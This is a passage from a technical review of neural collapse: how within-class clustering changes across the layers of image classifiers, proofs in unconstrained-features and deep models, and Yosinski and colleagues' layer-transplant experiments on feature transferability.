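A deeper network does not necessarily end with tighter clusters, because ρ can grow with the number of layers. On FashionMNIST, the 20-layer networks finished with a higher D than the 8-layer ones. The best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for FashionMNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti and Galanti, 2022) reports that collapse generally strengthens as layers are added, and that it extends to intermediate layers. The two results are compatible if extra layers help up to a point that depends on the dataset. The fifth layers of an 8-layer network and a 20-layer network can differ greatly in how far they have sorted the images by class.

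Within a layer, the nonlinear step seems to matter most. He and Su argue that it is essential, because linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear step that loses no information leaves the classes exactly as linearly separable as before. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained MNIST network before and after each operation, the largest improvement came from the first nonlinear step. The argument is only approximate for D, however, because a linear layer can lower D by shrinking directions in which pictures of the same class differ a lot. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a constant-rate fall for networks with no nonlinear steps.

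### An early fall and a plateau

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, came to a different view of where clustering happens. They trained a VGG11, a ResNet18 and MLP6, a network with six fully connected layers of 4,096 units. They trained each network on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with squared error, and continued until well after it had stopped making mistakes. At every fully connected or convolutional layer, they computed the NC1 measure, along with how much the class means varied in length and how far their angles were from the ideal. They also recorded how often the class with the nearest mean at that layer differed from the network's final label.

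Within-class variation fell in the shallower layers and then levelled off, but the angles between the class means kept moving towards the widest equal spacing through the whole depth of the network. The lengths of the class means also became more equal with depth, though less consistently. A late layer could therefore still rearrange the classes even where it no longer reduced the variation within them much.

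In the nearest-mean test, disagreement with the network's final label also fell and then levelled off, but at a later layer than within-class variation did. Parker and colleagues attribute the delay to the widening angles, which still help to tell classes apart. On MNIST and SVHN, the nearest mean matched the network's label for every training picture by a fairly shallow layer. On CIFAR-100, it did so only in the final layers. Networks with either of two other activation functions gave largely the same results.

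CIFAR-100 was also the only dataset on which training did not significantly reduce within-class variation, though the measurements were noisy. Parker and colleagues suggest testing whether the same thing happens with other difficult datasets. They used only training pictures, so their results do not show at which layer new pictures become easy to classify.

### A layer where collapse begins

In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) counted a layer as collapsed when its within-class variance divided by its total variance was below about 0.2. This is a much weaker requirement than the original NC1. The layer in the two-class example, with a within-class share of 0.1, would meet it even before its points moved closer together.

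The experiments used fully connected networks with ten hidden layers, convolutional networks with 20, and ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the loss was squared error. In networks that collapsed at the end, the share fell below the limit at some layer and stayed below it in every later layer. In these collapsed layers, choosing the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the whole network.

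The even spacing of NC2 was less consistent across layers. Class means came close to a simplex ETF in the deepest layers, but their lengths and angles could still vary in the first collapsed layers, especially in the convolutional networks. This agrees with Parker and colleagues' finding that the arrangement of the classes continues to improve after the clusters have become fairly tight.

Rangamani and colleagues also tested whether the collapsed layers need to be trained. They trained only the lower layers of a ten-layer fully connected network and fixed the weights of each layer above them as a simplex ETF. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but also fixing layers below 7 did.

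In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the fixed weights subtract the average activation from every activation and rescale the result slightly. A network with its upper layers fixed in this way is close to a shallower network, so the experiment mainly shows that six trainable layers are enough for these two easy datasets. It does not show that the upper layers of a normally trained network do nothing, because here the lower layers were trained with the fixed layers already in place.

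While searching for the settings that produced intermediate collapse most clearly, Rangamani and colleagues also found convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, that did not collapse. In these networks, within-class variance stayed high until the last layer and the class means did not form a simplex ETF. The researchers did not establish why these networks did not collapse when others did.

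### One curve on different scales

A constant rate, an early plateau and a collapse that starts partway through the network can be compatible findings. Suppose a network follows the law exactly, with D_0 = 50 and ρ = 0.5, and the classes differ along a single activation, as in the two-class example. D is then the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance, and the within-class share of the total variance is D/(1 + D).

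| Layer | D | Within-class share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 50 | 98% |
| 1 | 25 | 96% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 3 | 6.25 | 86% |
| 4 | 3.13 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.56 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 16% |

Every layer halves D, but the early layers' apparent contribution depends on the scale used. The first three layers take D from 50 to 6.25, which is 88% of its total fall, so on a linear axis the rest of the curve would look flat. On a logarithmic axis, they account for three eighths of the fall, because they are three of the eight layers. Measured by the within-class share, they account for only 14% of the fall, and the share does not drop below the 20% limit until layer 8.

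Parker and colleagues write that within-class variation falls linearly and then reaches a plateau, but their text does not specify whether this describes the measure or its logarithm. The plateau alone therefore does not establish a disagreement with He and Su. If the description refers to the measure itself, a constant rate of reduction would produce an apparent plateau. The linear early fall would then need explaining, since under He and Su's law the fall should slow from the first layer onwards. If it refers to the logarithm, the early layers follow the law and the plateau is a real departure from it, because the later layers have stopped reducing the variation by a constant factor.

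Even if the departure is real, the law would still hold for the networks in which He and Su observed it. Their standard network had 100 units per layer, compared with 4,096 in MLP6, and their weight decay was 50 times as strong. They also chose learning rates to get a good fit to the law, and they found a looser fit in ResNet18, one of the three networks that Parker and colleagues used.

Probe error, another measure, fell more in the second half of the ResNet-50 than in the first, but it can stay the same while the clusters tighten. A claim that clustering happens "early" or "late" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure and the axis. Testing for a constant rate requires comparing D from layer to layer as a ratio.

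### Repeating the measurements in 2026

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, reused the MLP6 design, with six hidden layers of 4,096 units and squared error. They trained it from ten random starts on each of four datasets. Once training was underway, NC1 fell with depth, and further training lowered it at every layer. This is evidence against a complete plateau in this type of network, though NC1 could still fall more slowly in deeper layers.

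At the last hidden layer, the average values before training and in the terminal phase were:

| Dataset | Before training | Terminal phase |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 |

CIFAR-100 started with the loosest clusters and ended with the tightest. The exception that Parker and colleagues reported therefore does not always occur when fully connected networks are trained on this dataset. Differences in learning rate or length of training may explain their result.

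The depth pattern also depends on the network's nonlinear rule. In the small MNIST networks studied in *Flat oceans*, how strongly pictures concentrated around their class means varied with both the rule and the layer, and so did the way this concentration changed later in training.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto then measured how strongly every pair of units in a layer correlates across the pictures of each class, which NC1 leaves out. They split each class at random into two halves and compared the halves' patterns of correlation. At the last hidden layer, the difference between the halves grew during training to between 14 and 242 times its initial value, depending on the dataset, whereas it should shrink if pictures of a class became alike in every respect. From the third hidden layer onwards, or the fourth on CIFAR-100, the increase was larger in deeper layers.

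Part of the explanation may be units that output zero for every picture of a class. By the end of training these made up 24% to 56% of the last hidden layer, and most of them were active for some other class. But when the researchers removed the units that output zero for every picture in at least a fifth of the classes, the difference between halves still grew at least 47-fold on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

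The result is compatible with NC1 because correlation does not depend on the size of the variation. Two units can correlate strongly even if both barely change from picture to picture. The variation within a class can therefore become very small while its pattern becomes less regular. The researchers used only one random split per network and present the link with collapse as a correlation, so the cause is still unknown.

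### Weak clustering and usefulness for other tasks

The same curves do not show that early layers are general, because a layer can leave the pictures unsorted by class without being general. The input pixels, for example, have the highest D of all under the law of He and Su, so they are the least organised by class. Yet a linear probe on the pixels mislabelled 99% of the ImageNet pictures, and few people would call pixels useful features for a linear classifier on another task.

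D is high when pictures of the same class differ a lot compared with the differences between class means. In an early layer, the differences within a class may include edges and textures that another task could use, as well as lighting or object position, which many tasks need to ignore. D can't distinguish between these two kinds of difference because both raise it.

The experiments also use the same labels for training and measurement. Alain and Bengio point out that a probe could be fitted to other labels, to test whether some other property of the picture is easy to read from a layer. He and Su suggest that their law could help when reusing layers for a new task, by showing how to balance the training of old and new layers. In their closest experiment to this, they kept the first ten layers of a trained FashionMNIST network fixed and added five new ones, and the law appeared again. This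 shows how new layers share the separation of classes when added to old ones, but it does not test the old layers on a different task.

The same gap exists in the last layers. In the experiment of Rangamani and colleagues, the last four layers did not need to learn anything for the network to classify its training classes well. Later work on the "tunnel", a stretch of late layers that compress activations while adding little accuracy, examines whether such layers discard what a new task would need. Rangamani and colleagues leave it to future research whether intermediate collapse can help in choosing features that transfer.

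## What has been proved about collapse

The measurements show that collapse is common, but not why it happens. The most complete proofs show that, in a simplified model of the last hidden layer, collapse is the arrangement of the training pictures that gives the lowest loss. Proofs that include earlier layers need stronger assumptions, and only a few theories explain why those layers cluster less.

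### A model with free activations

Weight decay penalises the earlier weights along with the classifier's weights W, but the earlier weights affect the classifier only through the activation vectors they produce. The unconstrained features model therefore leaves out the pictures and the earlier layers, and treats the last hidden layer's activation vectors as free variables. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) introduced the model and proved that the global minima of one version, based on squared error, are exactly the collapsed arrangements. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) justifies the simplification on the grounds that modern networks have enough adjustable weights to give their training pictures almost any activation vectors.

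Suppose there are C classes with n pictures each, and let h_ci be the activation vector of picture i in class c. With cross-entropy, the model chooses W, the biases b and all the vectors h_ci to minimise

(1/Cn) Σ_c Σ_i ℓ_c(W h_ci + b) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2Cn) Σ_c Σ_i ‖h_ci‖².

Here ℓ_c(z) = log Σ_k exp(z_k − z_c) is the cross-entropy for scores z when the correct class is c. The last term stands in for the weight decay on the earlier layers. Papers scale the penalties differently, but this does not change the argument.

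### Why the cheapest arrangement is collapsed

To see why within-class variation disappears, hold the classifier fixed and replace every activation vector in a class by the class mean μ_c. This has two effects:

- The loss does not rise. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. The scores depend linearly on h, so the loss at the class mean is at most the average loss over the class.
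- The penalty falls. The average of ‖h_ci‖² over a class equals ‖μ_c‖² plus the average of ‖h_ci − μ_c‖², and the replacement removes the second part.

In the earlier two-class example, class A had activations of 1 and 3, whose squares average 5. Moving both activations to their mean of 2 lowers the average square to 4, and this reduction of 1 equals the within-class variance. Any arrangement with within-class variation can therefore be improved, so at the optimum all pictures in a class have the same activations. This step requires the penalty on the activations, because otherwise pictures in the same class could differ, without raising the loss, along directions that the classifier ignores.

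The next step is to arrange the C points. For a picture of class c, let the margin m_ck be the score of class c minus the score of another class k. The loss for class c is then log(1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(−m_ck)). Convexity applies again: for a given average margin m, the loss is lowest when all the margins are equal. So

average loss ≥ log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−m)).

The biases cancel out of the average margin, which leaves

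m = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_c (w_c − w̄) · μ_c,

where w̄ is the average of the classes' weight vectors w_c. The penalties fix a price for the total squared length of the weights and of the class means. For given totals, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that m is largest when w̄ = 0 and every class mean is the same positive multiple of its weight vector, μ_c = t w_c. This is the alignment that NC3 describes.

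Equal spacing follows from the equal margins. For any two classes c and k,

t w_c · (w_c − w_k) + b_c − b_k = m,

t w_k · (w_k − w_c) + b_k − b_c = m.

Adding the two lines gives t‖w_c − w_k‖² = 2m. Every pair of weight vectors is therefore the same distance apart, and C equidistant points centred on zero form a simplex ETF. The class means form one too, since they are multiples of the weight vectors. The biases are also equal, so the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest mean, which is NC4.

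An example with three classes shows how the angles affect the loss. Every weight vector has length 1 and equals its class mean. When the vectors are 120 degrees apart, all the margins are 1.5 and the average loss is 0.369. If two of them move to 90 degrees apart, with the third at 135 degrees from both, the lengths and penalties stay the same but the average loss rises to 0.395. It rises because the third class's loss falls by less than the other two classes' losses increase.

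The penalties also determine how far apart the class means are. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) restates an exact solution for squared error without biases. The class means are at right angles to one another, and subtracting the overall mean turns them into a simplex ETF. With the penalties suitably scaled, each mean has squared length (1 − c)√(λ_W/λ_H), where c = √(λ_W λ_H). If c exceeds 1, the penalties are so strong that setting all the weights and activations to zero minimises the sum of the loss and penalties.

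The layer must also have at least C − 1 activations, because a simplex ETF of C vectors spans C − 1 dimensions. A layer with 512 activations therefore cannot hold one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Papyan and colleagues had already given an argument for equal spacing that does not involve training. They treated the class means as signals of limited strength sent over a noisy channel, with a linear classifier as the receiver. When the noise is weak, nearly all errors are mix-ups between the closest signals, so the best code puts the closest pair as far apart as possible, and that code is a simplex ETF.

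### Reaching the optimum

The model's objective is not convex in the weights and activations taken together, so training could in principle get stuck in a poor arrangement. Zhu and colleagues proved that it has no bad local minima. Their theorem covers cross-entropy with weight decay, equally large classes and a layer with enough activations for the number of classes. Under these conditions, every point where the slope is zero is one of two things:

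- a global minimum, where the class means and the classifier form a simplex ETF
- a strict saddle point, from which the objective curves downwards in at least one direction

Any training method that escapes strict saddle points, as stochastic gradient descent does, therefore converges to collapse in this model. Earlier proofs for cross-entropy covered only the global minima, and they put fixed limits on the size of the weights and activations, whereas most people who train networks use penalties instead.

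Zhu and colleagues also concluded that if the classifier always ends up as a simplex ETF, there is no need to train it. They fixed the classifier of a ResNet18 in this form and reduced the last hidden layer to one activation per class, which saved over 20% of the memory without reducing the network's accuracy on new pictures.

The theorem sets no limit on how long training takes. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies the same model without penalties, where the loss can always fall further as the scores grow, so no finite optimum exists. It proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges to the collapsed geometry. The proof requires the number of classes to be a power of two and the starting weights to be built from Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1 and −1 with perpendicular rows. From such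 a start, the weights keep their directions and only C − 1 strengths change, which makes the problem manageable.

Even then, training can first move away from collapse. Garrod and colleagues constructed starting points from which this happens, by natural measures of distance, when there are eight or more classes. Progress also slows exponentially as the scores grow, so training can stay near a saddle point for an arbitrarily long time. They show that starting from the usual small random weights steers training away from these regions. A guarantee about endless training is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, in training of realistic length, collapse does not emerge without weight decay.

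### What the free activations leave out

The objective contains the labels but not the pictures, so its optimum is the same whether the labels are correct or random. This fits the finding that networks also collapse on random labels. The optimum is also the same whether a class contains only airplanes or both airplanes and dogs, so the model can't explain the finer structure that Yang and colleagues found inside collapsed classes. The model also doesn't apply to test pictures, because a new picture has no activation vector until a network computes one.

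The model has no earlier layers either, so it makes no prediction about them. Even at the last hidden layer, the penalty on activations is only a substitute for the penalty on earlier weights in a real network, which depends on how large those weights must be to produce a given arrangement of activations from the actual pictures. Two equally compact arrangements can incur different penalties if one requires the network to separate pictures that look almost the same.

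### Collapse in several layers

One way to add depth is to free the activations of an earlier layer and keep the layers after it. In the deep unconstrained features model, the free activations H_1 pass through further layers with weights W_1 to W_L, and the objective is

squared error of W_L σ(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ(W_1 H_1)) + penalties on the squared size of H_1, W_1, …, W_L,

where σ is the ReLU rule, which replaces negative values with zero. L is the number of layers of activations in the model, so L = 1 is the original version with squared error. There are no biases, so full collapse here means that each class is a single point in every layer and the class means are at right angles.

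Earlier proofs had shown that full collapse is optimal for two classes at any depth, and for any number of classes when L = 2. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved that it is not optimal when L is 3 and there are at least ten classes, or when L is 4 or more and there are at least six. In their experiments it failed with fewer classes, from seven at L = 3 and from three at L = 4.

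The reason is the rank of the class means, which is the number of independent directions they span. Class means at right angles have rank C, so every layer must carry C separate directions. If the layers were linear, the smallest penalty for giving a direction strength s through L penalised factors would be proportional to s^(2/L). Ten directions of strength 1 would therefore incur a penalty of 10 units whatever the value of L. Five directions of strength 2 would incur 20 units with one factor, 10 with two and about 7 with four. As L grows, the penalty depends less on the strength of the directions and more on their number.

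Súkeník and colleagues built an arrangement that exploits this. For ten classes, take five features and assign each class a different pair of them, since five features form exactly ten pairs. In the middle layers, each class activates only its own two features:

| | Full collapse | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the class means in the middle layers | 10 | 5 |
| Cosine between two classes that share a feature | – | 1/2 |
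| Cosine between two classes that share none | 0 | 0 |

The class means are no longer equally spaced, and five directions are too few to give each of ten classes its own independent score. The final ReLU solves this by making each unit in the last hidden layer active only for the three classes that have neither feature of a particular pair, which produces a pattern of rank 10. When the number of classes C is large, the rank in the middle layers grows only like √C. When L is at least 4, the advantage over full collapse also grows with C.

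The equal spacing of NC2 fails, but within-class collapse still holds. Súkeník and colleagues prove that in every optimal solution, each class is a single point in the last hidden layer. For the other layers they prove an approximate version, using a slightly smoothed ReLU. All their experiments ended with tight classes in every layer, but they leave open whether this must always happen.

Training also finds these lower-loss solutions. With four layers and ten classes, gradient descent on the model ended with middle layers of rank 5 to 8, and sometimes with exactly the arrangement just described. Similarly, in a real ResNet20 with five extra fully connected layers and the standard form of weight decay, the third extra layer had rank 5 to 7 on MNIST and 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10. The weight decay was unusually strong, however, and weak weight decay or wide layers often led to full collapse instead.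 Súkeník and colleagues conclude that networks which fully collapse in several layers do so because of how training proceeds, not because that arrangement has the lowest loss.

This may help explain why Rangamani and colleagues found less even spacing in the first collapsed layers than in the deepest ones, although incomplete training could have the same effect. But the deep model does not predict uncollapsed early layers. Its first layer has free activations, so each class can gather at a single point there without earlier layers to bring its examples together. Tirer and colleagues point out that layered models of this kind have no within-class variation in any layer, whereas in real networks it falls gradually with depth.

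### Proofs with real inputs

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) brings the input data back into the analysis, but only for a network with a single hidden layer. The proof assumes orthogonally separable data, in which any two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one otherwise. This is a strong condition, because it means the inputs are already well sorted by class. Raw brightness values cannot meet it, since they are never negative and so their inner products can't be either, but Min and colleagues report that simple real data satisfy it approximately.

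The theorem assumes that the weights start small, that each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large, and that the data and starting weights meet some conditions that depend on the number of classes. Gradient flow without weight decay then proceeds in two phases. First, the hidden units turn towards the inputs, which makes the activation vectors of different classes perpendicular. Later, all the vectors of a class line up in one direction. Their lengths can still differ, because they depend on the inputs, so this is weaker than NC1. Rescaling every vector to the same length would complete the collapse. Because the network has only one hidden layer, the theorem makes no prediction about early and late layers.

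Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, cover deep networks trained from end to end by gradient descent. The essential assumption is that the network ends with at least two linear layers, meaning layers with no nonlinear step between them. The argument for NC1 has three steps:

1. A wide enough network fits its training labels almost exactly, so all pictures of a class get nearly the same scores.
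2. Any remaining within-class variation in the last hidden layer must therefore lie along directions that the classifier ignores.
3. Weight decay balances consecutive linear layers, so that W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} ≈ W_l W_lᵀ. The layer before the classifier then produces almost no output along directions that the classifier ignores, so the variation disappears.

The proof also requires a squared-error loss, a smooth nonlinear activation function, suitable starting weights and a first layer with at least as many units as there are training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first layer would need at least 50,000 units.

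Besides balance, even spacing requires the classifier to scale all class directions by about the same amount. Jacot and colleagues measure this by the ratio of the classifier's largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. When the n linear layers are balanced, each layer's ratio is the nth root of the ratio for the whole linear part. If the ratio for the whole part is 16, the classifier's ratio is 2 with four linear layers and about 1.4 with eight. The classifier's ratio therefore approaches 1 as the number of linear layers grows, which gives NC2 and NC3, provided that the ratio for the whole part stays bounded. Jacot and colleagues prove such a bound for solutions at the global optimum, and give a similar argument for solutions that remain stable at large learning rates.

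In their experiments, adding linear layers improved the spacing at the last hidden layer but had little effect on NC1. Deeper networks also relied less on the nonlinear rule in some layers, so nearly linear layers are not entirely artificial. However, the last nonlinear layers always relied on it heavily. The theorems apply only to the last hidden layer and do not show whether the early layers collapse.

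A different result covers ResNets and transformers, which pass their input forward and add a correction at each block. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that with cross-entropy or squared error, the global optimum gets closer to neural collapse as the number of blocks grows. The proof relies on the fact that many small corrections cost less weight decay than a few large ones. Suppose a network with one activation per layer has to multiply its input by e^a. With L blocks that each multiply it by 1 + a/L, the product approaches e^a, while the sum of the squared weights is only

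L × (a/L)² = a²/L.

For a = 1, that is 0.1 with ten blocks and 0.01 with a hundred. In the limit, the earlier layers add no penalty and can move the training pictures anywhere, so the problem reduces to a free-activation model. The network's LayerNorm steps, which give every activation vector the same mean and length, replace the penalty on activations. Apart from logarithmic factors, the distance from collapse shrinks at least as fast as 1/√L, so halving that bound takes about four times as many blocks.

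This is consistent with the low-rank result of 2024. A plain layer needs large weights just to pass a signal on, so each direction adds to the weight penalty in every layer. A residual block can copy its input with its weights set to zero, and so with no penalty, which removes the advantage of using fewer directions.

The clearest version of the theorem assumes one linear layer per block, but many real ResNets have two or more. With two layers of weight x = √(a/L) in each of L blocks, each block in the example above multiplies by 1 + x², and the total squared weight stays constant as L grows. Súkeník and colleagues can prove collapse in this case only if the weight decay on the earlier layers shrinks with depth, and they give a dataset for which constant weight decay rules it out. The theorem also describes global optima, which training may not reach. But in experiments with 2 to 34 blocks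 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, trained networks came closer to collapse as the number of blocks increased.

For earlier layers, the result covers any fixed number at the end of a sufficiently deep network, such as the last five, but these are a tiny share of the layers in a very deep network. It is an open question whether a constant share, such as the last tenth, collapses. The construction in the proof is also unlike ordinary training, because it moves the training pictures one at a time, with a separate group of blocks for each. Súkeník and colleagues expect a better solution to move all the pictures together, so that they collapse gradually, but they do not prove this.

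### Theories of the depth trend

Tirer and colleagues obtain a gradual decrease by tying the free activations to those of an earlier layer. They add the term

(β/2Cn) Σ_c Σ_i ‖h_ci − h⁰_ci‖²

to the squared-error model, where h⁰_ci is the earlier layer's fixed activation vector for the same picture. A large β means that the vector can hardly change from one layer to the next, as in a ResNet block with a small correction. The new activations are then almost the result of one small gradient step from the old ones. Along the path of such steps, with the classifier always at its best for the current activations, the ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) falls strictly until it reaches zero. For large enough β, the later layer therefore has less within-class variation than the earlier one.

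This predicts that early layers are less collapsed than later ones, but not how quickly collapse increases with depth. The argument applies most directly to a network built one layer at a time, and the theorem does not cover training all layers at once. When the researchers trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 layer by layer, freezing each layer before adding the next, within-class variation fell across ten layers.

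The same model predicts that, near full collapse, weight decay matters more in the layers before the classifier than in the classifier. As predicted, doubling or removing weight decay in those layers of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 changed the degree of collapse more than doing the same in the classifier.

The calculation in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* does give a rate. It assumes that the layers are linear and that the training inputs are exchangeable. This means that the table of inner products between inputs stays the same when one swaps two pictures of a class, or two whole classes. All pairs within classes are then equally similar, and so are all pairs from different classes. Each layer can be described by one number for the strength of within-class differences and another for between-class differences. Every layer multiplies the first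 number by t_W and the second by t_B, so

NC1 after l layers = NC1 of the input × (t_W/t_B)^l.

For networks of width N, the factor is about 1 − r/N, where r depends on the data and the architecture. If r/N is 0.1, NC1 is 90% of its input value after one layer and about 35% after ten, so early layers are much less collapsed than late ones. At large widths, the total reduction depends on depth and width only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves it about the same.

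The theory assumes exchangeable inputs, which makes the class means equally spaced in the input itself, so it does not explain how NC2 or NC3 arises. Real pictures meet this assumption approximately at best. The calculation also describes the most probable activations in a Bayesian treatment of the weights, not the result of ordinary training. Linear networks trained with added noise followed the predicted factor per layer, but only after a slower decrease in the first layers. Small nonlinear networks trained on artificial data collapsed more strongly in the deeper layers than predicted, though the theory gives only approximate values for them.

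Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, offer a mechanical analogy instead of a proof about networks. It consists of a row of blocks joined by springs, fixed at one end and pulled at the other. The stretch d_l of spring l represents how much layer l lowers the logarithm of Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). Friction on the blocks represents the network's nonlinear rule, and random jolts represent the randomness of training. The equations of motion give three cases:

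- Without friction or jolts, all the springs stretch equally. This corresponds to He and Su's constant rate per layer.
- With friction but no jolts, each block absorbs part of the pull, so the springs far from the pulled end stretch less. The difference between neighbouring springs is d_{l+1} − d_l = μ/k, where μ is the friction on movement towards the pull and k is the stiffness of the springs. The late layers then do most of the separating.
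- Strong jolts change the difference to about (μ − μ′)/2k, where μ′ is the friction on movement away from the pull. If μ′ is larger than μ, the early springs stretch most, which corresponds to early layers doing most of the separating.

Shi and colleagues linked the larger μ′ to how noise builds up through a network, which makes the gradients noisiest in the deepest layers. They then compared the analogy with networks trained on MNIST. They varied the activation function from purely linear to full ReLU, and changed the noise through errors in the data and labels, the learning rate, the batch size and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Each source of noise produced the same pattern as the springs. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed equally to the separation.

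Under this theory, the amount of clustering in early layers therefore depends on the training settings, as does the shape of the curve. In the analogy, the right amount of noise makes the line straight. One source of noise is the learning rate, which He and Su tuned. Strong noise could also produce an early fall and a later plateau like the one Parker and colleagues describe.

The analogy gives no formula for calculating friction from a network's weights or data, but it predicts the direction of some changes. In one convolutional network, most of the separation between classes happened in the late layers. More noise spread the separation more evenly across layers and improved accuracy on new pictures, as Shi and colleagues had expected.

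## Transplanting layers into a network for another task

Researchers test whether a layer's features work for another task by moving the layer into a network that has to learn that task. Yosinski and colleagues did this in 2014 with an eight-layer image classifier to find out how general each layer is, and whether features become specific at a single layer or over several. Their results are the main evidence that early layers are general and late layers specific.

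### The design

They randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an AlexNet on each set. Then, for every n from 1 to 7, they built a transplanted network:

1. They copied the first n layers of the network trained on A and froze them.
2. They gave the remaining layers new random weights.
3. They trained these remaining layers on B.

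If the transplanted network classifies the pictures in B as well as a network trained entirely on B, the copied layers are general with respect to B. If it does worse, these layers may be specific to A. Yosinski and colleagues also transplanted layers from B to A and pooled the results.

Layer 7 is the last hidden layer, so at n = 7 only the final classifier is new. This amounts to a linear probe for the other task's classes. At smaller n, the additional new layers make the test more lenient than a probe.

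### Copying layers back

A transplanted network could also do worse for a reason unrelated to specificity. Cutting a trained network in two and retraining only the upper part might lower its accuracy on any task. To measure this effect, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first n layers of the network trained on B, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B.

In this control, the original upper layers reached full accuracy on top of the frozen layers, so the frozen layers provide everything the task needs and a good set of upper weights exists. If the new layers do worse, training has failed to find such weights again.

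Yosinski and colleagues attribute these failures to co-adaptation. During the original training, neighbouring layers change together and come to depend on each other in complicated ways. If the lower layers are then frozen, the upper layers can't always relearn these dependencies on their own.

The control splits the loss of accuracy into two parts:

original − transplanted = (original − copied back) + (copied back − transplanted)

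The first bracket is the loss from broken co-adaptation, and the second is the loss from specificity. Suppose the original network scores 62%, the copied-back one 59% and the transplanted one 57%. Three of the five lost points come from broken co-adaptation and two from specificity. Without the copied-back network as a control, all five would look like specificity. The calculation assumes that new upper layers are about as hard to train on A's frozen layers as on B's.

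### Where accuracy was lost

The networks trained entirely on 500 classes had an accuracy of 62.5% on validation pictures. Compared with that, the losses were:

| Last frozen layer | Loss when copied back | Loss when transplanted | Main cause of the transplant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | almost none | – |
| 3 | small | small | co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | largest | larger | co-adaptation |
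| 6 or 7 | almost none | larger | specificity |

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, which was a new finding for layer 2.

In the middle of the network, most of the loss also appeared in the control, where the layers were reused for their own task. Without that control, the fall in accuracy from layer 3 onwards would have looked like the start of specialisation. Close to the output, only one or two layers had to be relearned, which was easy in the control. The transplants still lost accuracy at those depths because the features themselves were too specific to the original task, and this loss built up over several layers.

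With all seven layers frozen, the transplanted network lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy. It still classified about 54% of images correctly across 500 classes the frozen layers had not been trained on, compared with 0.2% for guessing. The last hidden layer was therefore specific only in that it worked less well for the new classes than for the old ones.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

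A random split produces two similar tasks. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, so each half gets six or seven of them on average, and features that help recognise a lynx probably also help recognise a leopard.

For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues split the ImageNet classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural classes. They assigned most classes using ImageNet's hierarchy and sorted the remaining 68 by hand. Pizza and bagels were counted as man-made, and bananas and volcanoes as natural.

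Accuracy now fell faster with each additional frozen layer, and the drop reached 25 points at layer 7. The paper reports no copied-back networks for this split. In the random split, copying layers back hardly lowered accuracy at layer 7, so most of the 25-point drop probably arises because the layers are specific to their original task.

The loss in performance therefore depends on both the layer and the new task, so the claim "layer 7 is specific" is incomplete without the original and new tasks.

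### Learned features and random ones

Early layers might transfer well simply because almost any filters would do. Earlier research gave this idea some support, since random filters worked almost as well as learned ones in networks with two or three layers trained on Caltech-101, a small dataset.

Accuracy in the AlexNet fell quickly when Yosinski and colleagues froze one or two layers of random weights, while freezing one or two layers learned on the other task barely reduced it. The near-chance accuracy with three random layers is less informative, because training failed to converge. Even layers learned on the dissimilar half of ImageNet did better than random ones, so the early layers are general because of what they learned.

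Yosinski and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains the difference from the earlier research. If a fully trained network overfits a small dataset, random filters perform well by comparison. Their own network overfitted little. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 1,300 pictures per class increased its accuracy only from 54.1% to 55.2%, which suggests that it already had nearly enough data. The explanation is unconfirmed because the experiments also differed in layer sizes and nonlinear rule.

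### Transplants that keep learning

In another version of the experiment, Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned the copied layers instead of freezing them. The copied-back networks then no longer lost accuracy. The transplanted networks beat networks trained entirely on the new task by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when they kept at least five copied layers.

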